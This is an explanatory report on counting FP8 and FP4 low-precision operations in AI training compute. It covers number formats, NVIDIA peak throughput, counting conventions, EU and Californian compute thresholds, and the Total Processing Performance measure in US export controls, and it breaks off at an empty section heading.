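# Counting low-precision FP8 and FP4 operations in AI training compute trends

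## How training compute is counted, and what BF16, FP8 and FP4 are

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare models from different years and to plot how quickly the resources behind AI have grown. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one multiplication or one addition. Training a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP, according to the chip maker NVIDIA's 2025 paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. One yottaFLOP is 10²⁴ operations.

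Totals of training operations were fairly easy to compare while most large training runs used 16-bit numbers, lately in a format called BF16. Newer chips can also compute in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, FP8 and FP4, which allow several times as many operations per second but are less precise. Anyone adding up operations therefore has to decide how much to count an FP4 multiplication relative to a BF16 one. Some analysts count each as one operation. Others weight an operation by its number of bits, express every chip's speed in a single reference format, or discount low-precision operations according to the quality of the model they produce.

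The decision matters because the same machine has a different peak speed in each number format. NVIDIA publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). The site's peak speed is 160 exaFLOP per second in BF16, 700 in FP8 and 1,400 in NVFP4, NVIDIA's own 4-bit format, where exa stands for 10¹⁸. The largest figure is almost nine times the smallest, although the building and its power supply are the same. The chips are already on the market, and the Vera Rubin platform that carries them brought in $20 billion in its first quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

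### FLOP, peak throughput and utilisation

FLOP is a count, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) is a rate. Datasheets tend to write the rate as FLOPS, which is easy to misread as the plural of FLOP. Chips usually multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum in one step. Some papers count this step as one operation, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, counts it as two FLOP because chip makers quote chip speeds that way.

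Peak throughput is the highest FLOP/s that a chip's maker quotes for a given number format. NVIDIA notes that its peak rates for the A100, a chip from 2020, assume the boost clock, which is the higher clock speed a chip reaches when power and temperature allow. Real runs stay well below the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that a training run achieves. Epoch AI puts it at around 30 to 50 percent for large distributed runs. The percentage is meaningful only if the number format of the peak is specified, because the peak differs between formats. For example, a GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 system has a peak of 2.5 petaFLOP/s in BF16, 5 in FP8 and 10 in FP4 (peta is 10¹⁵). If it sustains 1 petaFLOP/s during training, its utilisation is 40 percent of the BF16 peak, 20 percent of the FP8 peak or 10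 percent of the FP4 peak.

### Counting from the model and counting from the hardware

Some developers publish the training compute of their models. When they do not, there are two main ways to estimate it, and they need different information.

Counting from the model starts with the arithmetic that the model itself requires. In the forward pass the model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many. Together:

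training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula counts only "active" parameters because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters. For example, NVIDIA's NVFP4 paper describes a model with 12 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. NVIDIA trained this model twice, once in FP8 and once in NVFP4, and the estimate is the same for both runs because the formula does not include the number format.

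The factor of 6 is a rule of thumb, and it overestimates the training compute of the original Transformer by about a third. Epoch AI counted that model's operations layer by layer and got 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token for the forward pass and about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the whole training run. Applying the rule to all of the model's roughly 210 million parameters gives about 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the excess comes from the embedding tables, which hold many parameters but are only used to look up values and so involve almost no arithmetic. Such tables hold a smaller share of the parameters in large modern models.

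Counting from the hardware starts with what the chips could have done in the time available:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak throughput × utilisation

Epoch AI illustrates this with an image model, iGPT-L, whose developer disclosed about 2,500 V100-days of training (the V100 is an older NVIDIA chip). The chip's peak speed depends on the number format, which the developer had not disclosed. Epoch AI assumed FP16, a 16-bit format, because a large company trained the model in 2020, and so used the V100's FP16 peak of 125 teraFLOP/s (125 × 10¹²). Multiplying the 2,500 V100-days by 86,400 seconds per day, this peak and a utilisation of 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

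On current chips, a wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. Suppose an analyst knows only that a run used 10,000 GB200 GPUs for 30 days, and guesses a utilisation of 35 percent. The estimate is 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the run was in BF16, 4.5 × 10²⁵ in FP8 and 9.1 × 10²⁵ in FP4. Confusing BF16 with FP4 by itself changes the estimate by a factor of four, while Epoch AI's highest confidence grade, "Confident", is for estimates that should be within a factor of three of the true value.

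The error comes from multiplying the peak for one format by a utilisation measured against the peak for another. In the GB200 example above, 40 percent of 2.5 petaFLOP/s and 20 percent of 5 petaFLOP/s both equal 1 petaFLOP/s, so either pair gives the right total, but 40 percent of 5 petaFLOP/s gives twice that. An analyst who applies a typical utilisation from older BF16 runs to an FP8 or FP4 peak implicitly assumes that the newer run achieved the same share of its higher peak.

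When it can, Epoch AI calculates a model's training compute from its parameters and training tokens, because estimates based on hardware usually require an assumption about utilisation. It applies no multiplier for number format with either method. But developers of leading models often disclose neither parameters nor tokens. For GPT-4, Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports of the hardware and the training time. A data centre that has yet to train anything has no model to count from. Not knowing the number format is therefore a problem mainly for closed models and new clusters, which are at the recent end of the trend lines.

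### How a floating-point number works

A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation, which writes 0.00032 as 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. It has three fields: a sign bit, an exponent that sets the number's size as a power of two, and a mantissa that holds its digits. More exponent bits widen the range between the smallest and largest numbers, and more mantissa bits reduce the gaps between numbers within that range. The lengths of these two fields are usually abbreviated, so E4M3 means four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, in addition to the sign bit.

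The industry standard for low-precision formats, which Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, wrote for a group of companies that included AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA, defines the value of a number with sign S, exponent E and mantissa M as

v = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

where m is the number of mantissa bits and the bias is a fixed offset that lets the exponent go negative. If E is zero, the leading 1 drops out and the exponent becomes 1 − bias, which makes room for zero and for a few very small numbers.

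In the 4-bit format, E2M1, the bias is 1 and there is a single mantissa bit. Four bits allow sixteen codes, few enough to list in full:

| Exponent and mantissa bits | 00 0 | 00 1 | 01 0 | 01 1 | 10 0 | 10 1 | 11 0 | 11 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign bit 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Sign bit 1 | −0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −6 |

In the last column, for example, E = 3 and M = 1, so the magnitude is 2² × 1.5 = 6. Because 0 and −0 are equal, FP4 has fifteen distinct values, with none between 4 and 6.

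The wider formats follow the same scheme. FP32, the 32-bit format that was standard for AI training until about 2019, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, and BF16 has 8 and 7. In *fp8 training from Hopper to Blackwell*, the Meta researcher Wehrstedt compares FP16 and BF16. FP16 has finer steps but a narrow range. During training, numbers that were too large became infinite, and small gradients (the values used to update each parameter) rounded to zero. BF16 kept the full range of FP32 at lower precision, and training coped well with that.

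FP8 can't keep BF16's eight exponent bits, because those plus a sign bit would take nine bits. It therefore has a smaller range than BF16 as well as less precision. BF16 goes up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, while the two versions of FP8, E4M3 and E5M2, go up to 448 and 57,344. E5M2 has coarser steps than E4M3.

### Block scaling, MXFP4 and NVFP4

Most numbers inside a neural network are far smaller than 1, and their sizes vary widely. Rounding them directly to FP4 would turn nearly all of them into zero. Storing a scale factor with each group of numbers avoids this. The numbers are divided by the factor, rounded to the nearest values FP4 can represent, and later multiplied by the factor again.

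For the numbers 0.003, −0.012, 0.0007 and 0.018, the scale factor is 0.018 / 6 = 0.003, which maps the largest number to 6, the top of the FP4 range. Dividing by this factor gives 1, −4, 0.23 and 6, which round to 1, −4, 0 and 6. Three of the numbers are stored exactly, and the smallest becomes 0. If the group also contains an outlier of 0.18, the scale factor rises to 0.03 and the original four numbers round to 0, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Two of them are now stored as 0, and −0.012 and 0.018 come back as −0.015 and 0.015.

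One large value thus degrades every number that shares its scale factor, which would be millions of numbers if one factor covered a whole matrix. Block scaling limits the damage by giving each small group of neighbouring numbers its own factor. Coarser scaling can be enough for FP8, and developers have used factors for whole matrices, rows or blocks, but FP4 leaves much less room for coarse scaling.

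MXFP4, the open industry standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers. Each block's scale factor is an 8-bit number with an exponent but no mantissa, so it can only be a power of two. In the example above, the ideal factor was 0.003, but MXFP4 would have to use 2⁻⁸, about 0.0039. Dividing the largest number, 0.018, by this factor gives 4.6, which rounds to 4. Multiplying back gives 0.0156, a 13 percent error that the ideal factor would have avoided.

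NVFP4 uses shorter blocks than MXFP4 and a different type of scale factor. Each block has 16 numbers, so an outlier reduces the precision of fewer neighbouring values. The scale factor is an FP8 number in E4M3, whose mantissa bits let it come within about 6 percent of the ideal value. E4M3 has a limited range and could not represent 0.003 accurately, so NVFP4 first uses a further factor, in FP32, to scale the whole matrix into a suitable range. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes the format as storing at least one value in 16, the largest in each block, at close to FP8 precision. MXFP8 applies the MXFP4 scheme, with blocks of 32 and power-of-two factors, to 8-bit numbers.

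MXFP4 and NVFP4 take slightly more than 4 bits per number because they also store scaling factors. A block of 32 numbers in MXFP4 needs 32 × 4 bits plus 8 bits for its factor, or 4.25 bits per number. NVFP4 needs 4.5 bits per number, not counting the single factor for the whole matrix.

### What "FP8 training" and "FP4 training" mean

A training run labeled FP8 or FP4 uses that format for the inputs of its large matrix multiplications, which account for most of the operations. No large run does all of its arithmetic in these formats. NVIDIA's chips have dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, called Tensor Cores. There is little reason to convert the other operations because, as Wehrstedt points out, only work that goes through the Tensor Cores gets faster in FP8.

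A typical layer of a language model requires three matrix multiplications per training step. One computes the layer's output in the forward pass. The other two, in the backward pass, compute how the loss changes with the layer's inputs and with its weights. Each multiplication takes 2 FLOP per parameter and token, which gives the 6 in the rule of thumb. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 method, all three take FP4 inputs in the layers that use the format. The Tensor Core multiplies the FP4 numbers, applies the scale factors of the blocks, adds up the products in higher precision, and outputs the result in BF16 or FP32.

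The outputs have to be kept in a wider format than FP4, because 4 × 4 already exceeds the largest FP4 value and each output is a sum of thousands of products. Summing products accurately is a problem even in FP8 training. Wehrstedt reports that on NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the fast way of summing FP8 products inside the Tensor Core was too inaccurate for the backward pass, and the fix was to copy partial sums out to an FP32 register at regular intervals.

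The optimiser, the part of the program that updates the model, also keeps a master copy of every weight in a wide format. In NVIDIA's method, that copy, the accumulated gradients and the optimiser's running statistics are all in FP32. A single update may change a weight by a tiny fraction of its value, and most updates would be lost to rounding in FP4, where the next value above 4 is 6. The program makes a fresh low-precision copy of the master weights for the multiplications. NVIDIA also left attention, embeddings, normalisation and a minority of the ordinary layers in BF16 or FP32.

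A training run labeled "FP4" contains operations in at least two formats, usually more, and its total operation count combines them. Developers rarely publish the proportions, so anyone using a counting method that treats formats differently usually has to guess them.

### Peak throughput by format

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the American think tank IFP, cautions that comparisons of chips across number formats are not like for like. NVIDIA's own figures show how far the formats have diverged. The A100 figures come from a 2021 NVIDIA datasheet, and the B200 and GB200 figures from a 2026 one. Figures for the H100, B300, GB300 and Rubin come from their NVIDIA product pages. Where a page gives only a total for a server or rack, the figure is that total divided by the number of GPUs.

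Dense peak throughput per GPU, in petaFLOP/s:

| GPU (generation) | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Fastest format relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | 0.31 | none | none | 1× |
| H100 (Hopper) | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | 2× |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 4× |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 4× |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 6× |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 6× |
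| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 8.75× |

The B200 and GB200 have the same kind of GPU, as do the B300 and GB300. The "G" versions combine the GPU with NVIDIA's Grace processor and run slightly faster.

On the H100, B200 and GB200, halving the number of bits doubles the speed. This pattern ends with Blackwell Ultra, whose B300 chip performs three times as many operations per second in FP4 as in FP8. The B300 is 50% faster than the B200 in FP4 but exactly as fast in FP8 and BF16. On Rubin, FP8 is more than four times as fast as BF16, and FP4 is twice as fast as FP8. These ratios depend on how much circuitry NVIDIA chose to devote to each format, not on bit width alone. For example, Blackwell chips can also compute with 6-bit numbers, but no faster than with 8-bit ones.

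All the figures in the table are dense, meaning they exclude the speedup from structured sparsity, but many published figures include it. This feature, which NVIDIA's chips have had since the A100, skips part of the work when a matrix has zeros in a fixed pattern. It doubles the quoted speed on most chips and formats. Ordinary pretraining does not produce such matrices, and NVIDIA acknowledged in the A100 datasheet that the feature more readily benefits inference (running finished models). For Rubin, NVIDIA labels the dense FP4 figure of 35 petaFLOP/s "training" and a sparse figure of 50 petaFLOP/s "inference".

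Other pages give the distinction between sparse and dense figures only in footnotes. The H100 page lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, with an asterisk marking both as sparse. NVIDIA's page for the GB200 rack of 72 GPUs lists FP4 as "1,440 | 720" petaFLOP/s, sparse then dense, but for FP8 it lists only the sparse figure, 720. The dense FP8 figure is 360, so FP4 is twice as fast, but a reader who compares the dense FP4 figure with the only FP8 figure listed would conclude that the two formats run at the same speed.

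Halving a sparse figure does not always give the dense one. For Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA quotes 20 petaFLOP/s sparse and 15 dense in FP4, so halving would give 10, the speed of the previous chip.

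## The case for counting every operation as one

One-for-one counting treats every multiplication or addition as one operation, whether its inputs have 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. A Rubin GPU running at its peak would therefore add almost nine times as many operations to a total in NVFP4 as in BF16. OpenAI used this rule in a 2018 study of training compute, Epoch AI applies it throughout its database, and the European Commission tells developers to use it when checking their models against the thresholds in EU law.

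### One-for-one counting in compute trends

In *AI and compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and grown more than 300,000-fold. According to a footnote, it counted each addition and each multiplication as one operation "regardless of numerical precision". OpenAI conceded that this made "FLOP" "a slight misnomer". Its unit was the petaflop/s-day, or 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations).

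OpenAI wanted a number that would track how powerful the best models were, and judged that the compute used to train a single model would do this better than GPU speed or the capacity of the largest data centre. It therefore tried to estimate the number of operations each training run had performed, rather than the number the hardware could theoretically have performed.

Number formats caused few problems at the time, even when OpenAI had to estimate compute from the hardware used. For example, the image-recognition model AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GTX 580 GPUs. OpenAI used one peak speed for this chip, 1.58 teraFLOP/s, assumed 33 percent utilisation, and got 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting the model's operations instead gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI published both kinds of estimate for four more models, and the two differed by at most about 40 percent.

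Epoch AI makes no adjustment for "operations potentially being more valuable under different tensor formats or precisions", and it counts the integer operations used in some older models the same way. It records each model's number format in a separate field, which a language model helps fill in (with a 4 percent error rate on a test set of 192 models). Anyone who prefers a weighted count can use this field to apply weights to the recorded totals.

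### Thresholds in EU and Californian law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and mitigate its risks. The article that sets this threshold doesn't distinguish between number formats, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision." This instruction applies whether a developer counts from the hardware or from the model, and it also covers a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission will usually regard a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose.

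The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Steptoe reports in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that they leave the existing obligations for general-purpose models in place. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that the threshold is still 10²⁵.

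California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) states that developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional disclosure duties and that the law provides for annual updates to its definitions.

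The phrase "integer or floating-point" contains no reference to bit width, and it prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by training in an integer format. EU law is less clear on this point, because both the Act's threshold and the Commission's counting rule refer only to floating-point arithmetic. (US export controls on chips do take bit width into account, but they measure hardware and not training runs.)

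An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, combined the same phrase with a cost test. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, *SB 1047*, the bill would have covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The cost test would have made coverage depend indirectly on the number format, because a developer that performs 10²⁶ operations in a faster format needs the chips for less time and pays less. The bill might therefore have covered a model if it was trained in BF16 but not if it was trained in FP4.

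### Counting from the model alone

The basic argument for one-for-one counting is that the total should measure how much arithmetic a training run involved, leaving the value of that arithmetic as a separate question. This method is also practical, because anyone who knows the sizes of a model and its training dataset can reproduce the figure.

Nemotron 3 Ultra, a language model that NVIDIA pretrained in NVFP4, is a good example. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the model has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token, and pretraining used 20 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives

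6 × (55 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The result would be the same for BF16 or FP8. It is about two-thirds of the EU threshold and 7 percent of California's. However, it covers only pretraining, and both jurisdictions also count the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed.

A weighted count would take more work. NVIDIA kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers in higher precision, along with the embeddings, the attention projections and several other components. To weight FP4 and BF16 operations differently, an analyst would have to calculate how many of the 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations took place in each of these components. That is feasible for this model, because NVIDIA has published its architecture in detail, but not for most closed models.

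The simple formula is also fairly accurate. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked it against a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from the detailed calculation, which accounted for the length of the training texts.

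Even so, this total can omit some of the work the chips did. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. The Commission lets developers leave out this recomputation. The rule counts the arithmetic that the model requires, so it already involves a choice about which work matters.

### Continuity and other efficiency gains

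Counting every operation as one is also consistent with how Epoch AI's long-term series treats an earlier drop in precision. Most models used FP32 before 2019 and 16-bit formats afterwards, and Epoch AI did not correct its series for the change. If analysts discounted FP8 and FP4 operations for having fewer bits, they would also have to revise the older entries to be consistent, since a BF16 operation has half as many bits as an FP32 one.

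This is a good reason not to start weighting halfway through a series, but it does not show that the original convention was right. The move to 16 bits was also easier to ignore, because a factor of two was only one of the roughly 18 doublings in OpenAI's chart, and OpenAI aimed for each estimate to be accurate to within a factor of two or three. By contrast, FP4 is at least four times as fast as BF16 on recent chips.

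Adjusting for number format could lead to adjustments for everything else that makes training more efficient. Better data and algorithms help developers get more out of each operation, but neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI adjusts its totals for them. Article 51 of the AI Act instead requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary "in light of evolving technological developments", such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The count can then stay simple, and regulators can decide separately how much compute should trigger obligations.

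The analogy with algorithms is imperfect, however. A better algorithm reduces the operations needed to reach a given level of quality, so a one-for-one count tends to understate progress. A lower-precision format lets the same chips perform more operations in the same time, but each is less exact. If those operations contribute less to the model, the count overstates how much useful compute has grown. An analyst could therefore correct for number format without having to correct for every algorithmic improvement as well.

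### Whether precision matters at equal FLOP

In their proposed guidance for developers, Erben and colleagues write, "All operations should be counted equally regardless of precision". They argue that a model trained in FP32 with, for example, 10²⁶ operations will perform only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number. Developers therefore choose the shorter format for its speed.

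If that is correct, weighting by bits would make compute a worse guide to capability. The FP32 run would score twice as high as the FP16 run, although the two models were almost equally good. This matters to regulators because Erben and colleagues recommend compute thresholds mainly as a way to identify the most capable models before release.

They offer little evidence for the formats now in dispute. Their comparison is between 32 and 16 bits, and they cite no experiment for it. Their guidance extends the conclusion to FP8 but does not mention FP4. At the time, they regarded FP16 as the industry standard and FP8 as promising. NVIDIA has since reported training losses for Nemotron 3 Ultra within 0.4 percent of BF16 on average, which is consistent with their claim. But the claim has to be tested again for each new format, because halving precision again may degrade training more than the last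 halving did.

The main endorsements of the rule are also not independent of one another, because their agreement partly reflects the judgement of the same small group of specialists. Two of the study's four authors, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, had co-written Epoch AI's 2022 guide to estimating training compute. When drafting its guidelines, the Commission took advice from the expert pool that produced the study.

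One-for-one counting weakens another of the study's arguments for compute thresholds. Erben and colleagues note that compute correlates with money, so a threshold directs regulation at the developers with the most resources. But if a new format doubles training speed, each operation costs about half as much. A fixed threshold then also applies to developers with smaller budgets, even if chip prices and rental rates stay the same.

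### Binary networks as a test case

Erben and colleagues do not apply their rule consistently to extremely low precision. They suggest that for BitNet, a type of language model with one-bit weights, the usual training compute estimate of 6ND could fall to as little as 0.16ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Multiplying by a one-bit weight means keeping a number or flipping its sign, so the chip does additions but hardly any true multiplications.

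The reduction is based on energy use. By the paper's figures, multiplication and addition take 7.66 picojoules in an ordinary FP16 model (5.21 for the multiplication and 2.45 for the addition) and 0.20 picojoules in BitNet, a ratio of 38.3. Dividing the factor of 6 by this ratio gives about 0.16. A footnote calls the result a formula for inference, although the factor of 6 comes from training.

In the same passage, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations a binary network actually performs rather than their full-precision equivalents, which would give a very different answer. Removing all the multiplications and keeping all the additions would halve the total to 3ND. The total could fall further if the chip skipped additions where a value is zero, but an energy ratio does not measure how many operations the chip skips.

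For a binary model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the choice would decide how EU law treats it:

| Method | Formula | Total (FLOP) | Relative to the 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate | 6ND | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 20 percent above |
| Additions only | 3ND | 6 × 10²⁴ | 40 percent below |
| Energy ratio | 0.16ND | 3.2 × 10²³ | 97 percent below |

Using energy ratios is a form of weighting, and the same reasoning would justify a discount for FP8 and FP4, whose simpler multiplications also take less energy than BF16 ones. Supporters of one-for-one counting could reply that binary networks use a different kind of arithmetic, whereas an FP4 multiplication is still a multiplication. That reply would justify leaving out the multiplications that binary networks don't perform, but not dividing the total by 38. Supporters could instead give every one-bit operation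 full weight, which follows OpenAI's original wording but makes it harder to argue that operations in different formats are comparable.

### Hardware-based estimates

Counting every operation as one removes the number format from the definition of training compute. The format still matters when someone estimates the total from hardware, because the peak throughput and the utilisation have to refer to the same format. Developers can measure the utilisation of their own runs, but outsiders usually have to assume a typical value and may combine it with the peak for the wrong format.

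This is awkward for regulators, because Erben and colleagues mainly recommend hardware-based measurement for regulatory use. This method works for any training technique and does not require developers to reveal their models' design. Erben and colleagues specify that the peak must match the format used in training, but the Commission's formula refers only to the "peak theoretical performance" of the chips.

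The Commission illustrates the formula with an unnamed language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. It assumes a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, the H100's dense figure for BF16, and 50 percent utilisation, which gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission does not state which format the developer used. If the run had reached 50 percent of the FP8 peak, the total would have been 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Such an error far exceeds the Commission's limit. Developers may use any method, but their estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. Assuming twice the correct peak doubles the estimate, which is an error of 50 percent of the reported figure, and assuming half the correct peak halves it, which is an error of 100 percent. Confusing BF16 with FP4 on a GB200 produces errors of 75 or 300 percent, depending on the direction. A twofold overestimate would put a run the size of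 Nemotron 3 Ultra at 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold, and a twofold underestimate could put a run of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP below it.

Erben and colleagues propose making two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model, and taking their harmonic mean, an average that falls closer to the smaller number. This reduces the error but does not reliably bring it within the limit. If the model-based estimate is correct and the hardware-based estimate is twice the true total, the average is 1.33 times the true total and the error is 25 percent of the reported figure. If the hardware-based estimate is instead half the true total, the average is two-thirds of the true total and the error is 50 percent. Someone with a reliable model-based estimate would do better to use it alone.

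Comparing the two estimates may not reveal the mistake either. Erben and colleagues report that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 ± 0.68 across 23 models in Epoch AI's database for which both were possible. Confusing BF16 with FP8 would typically cause a discrepancy of a factor of two, which would not stand out among differences of that size.

Erben and colleagues also consider GPUs that run several jobs at once, such as training in FP16 and inference in FP8. Monitoring tools cannot separate the jobs' utilisation, so they advise using the peak throughput of the shortest format. They accept that this may overestimate the total, since a regulator concerned about risk would rather count too much than too little. On Rubin, where the FP8 peak is more than four times the BF16 peak, this method could inflate the estimate for a BF16 training run by a similar factor.

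Unreported precision made training compute hard to estimate even before FP8. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on a single V100, but its developers did not report the precision or whether they used the chip's Tensor Cores. Epoch AI thinks these missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. It gives MedBERT as an example of an estimate that might warrant its second confidence grade, "Likely", which allows for an error of up to a factor of ten in either direction.

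## The case for weighting by bits or using one reference format

Bit-weighted and reference-format counting are both meant to compare hardware without treating a change of number format as growth. Bit-weighted counting multiplies each operation by the number of bits in its format, so a chip that runs twice as fast in a format with half as many bits gets the same score in both. Reference-format counting uses only each chip's speed in one chosen format.

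Both methods help when a developer has not disclosed the format. In the earlier example of 10,000 GB200 GPUs running for 30 days, the one-for-one estimate was four times as high for FP4 as for BF16. Multiplying each estimate by the number of bits in its format gives 3.6 × 10²⁶ for every format. With FP8 as the reference format, the GPUs had the capacity of 25,000 H100s, so the run took the equivalent of 18 million H100-hours, whatever format it used. Both figures describe how much hardware the developer used and for how long, not the number of operations in the run.

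### Total Processing Performance

US export controls use bit weighting to decide which AI chips need a licence. Their measure is Total Processing Performance (TPP), and its definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls. It defines the measure as

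TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of combined multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Because datasheets already include the factor of 2, TPP is simply the dense peak throughput in teraFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits.

The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, so multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one counts as an 8-bit operation, even if a wider format holds the running sum. If a chip supports several formats, the rules use whichever gives the highest TPP, so a manufacturer can't lower a chip's score by advertising its speed in a format that gives a lower one.

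The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits or 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. Lower thresholds apply to chips with a high TPP for their area. The regulations still use TPP. In the copy on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in August 2026, licence applicants must add up the TPP of all the chips in each product they want to export.

NVIDIA's peak speeds give the following scores:

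| GPU | BF16 speed × 16 | FP8 speed × 8 | FP4 speed × 4 | TPP (highest score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | none | none | 4,992 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | none | 15,832 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

For the H100 and B200, the choice of format doesn't affect the score (the two H100 scores differ only because of rounding). The B300 scores the same as the B200 in BF16 and FP8, but its extra FP4 speed makes its TPP 50 percent higher. On Rubin, FP8 and FP4 give the same score, while BF16 gives less than half that.

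The thresholds influence how companies design chips. NVIDIA made the H20, a slower relative of the H100, to comply with the export rules of the time. IFP lists the H20's FP8 speed as 296 teraFLOP/s, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400, one of the lower thresholds.

One can apply the same weights to a training run by multiplying the number of operations in each format by the format's bits and adding the results. Suppose that 80 percent of the 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations in Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining were in FP4 and 20 percent in BF16. The average operation would have 6.4 bits, and the weighted total would be 4.2 × 10²⁵, half of it from BF16. If only 10 percent of the operations were in BF16, the total would fall to 3.4 × 10²⁵. A weighted total therefore depends heavily on the few layers that a developer keeps in a wider format.

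### Why bits might be a good measure of hardware

The best argument for bit weighting is that it tracks the physical resources that arithmetic needs. IFP explains that circuits for adding and multiplying shorter numbers are simpler and fit more densely on a chip. Shorter numbers also need less memory and bandwidth. If a 4-bit operation needs about half the circuitry, energy and data movement of an 8-bit one, a chip of a given size can perform about twice as many. The number of operations multiplied by their bit width then stays roughly constant, so it measures the size of the machine regardless of the format used.

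The resources an operation needs are only roughly proportional to its bit width. Storage and data movement are nearly proportional, apart from the scale factors that FP4 formats add. The work of multiplication falls faster than bit width. Long multiplication of two n-digit binary numbers takes n² one-digit products. Counting the leading 1, BF16 has eight digits to multiply, the E4M3 version of FP8 has four and FP4 has two, so they need 64, 16 and 4 products. The hardware adds up the results in a wide format in every case, so the work of addition falls little. Weighting by bits is a compromise between these effects.

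IFP's figures for eight-GPU servers show a case where taking the highest score makes TPP a worse guide to physical resources than FP8 speed. A B300 server has a maximum power draw of 15.1 kilowatts, 6 percent more than a B200 server's 14.3, and a median rental price of $41.24, 16 percent more than the B200 server's $35.40. Its TPP is 50 percent higher, but its FP8 speed is the same, so an FP8 comparison comes closer to the differences in power and price.

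An analyst could drop that rule and use the BF16 score. But Rubin's BF16 score is less than half its FP8 score, and the arithmetic doesn't show which better represents the chip.

### Whether equal bits mean equal training

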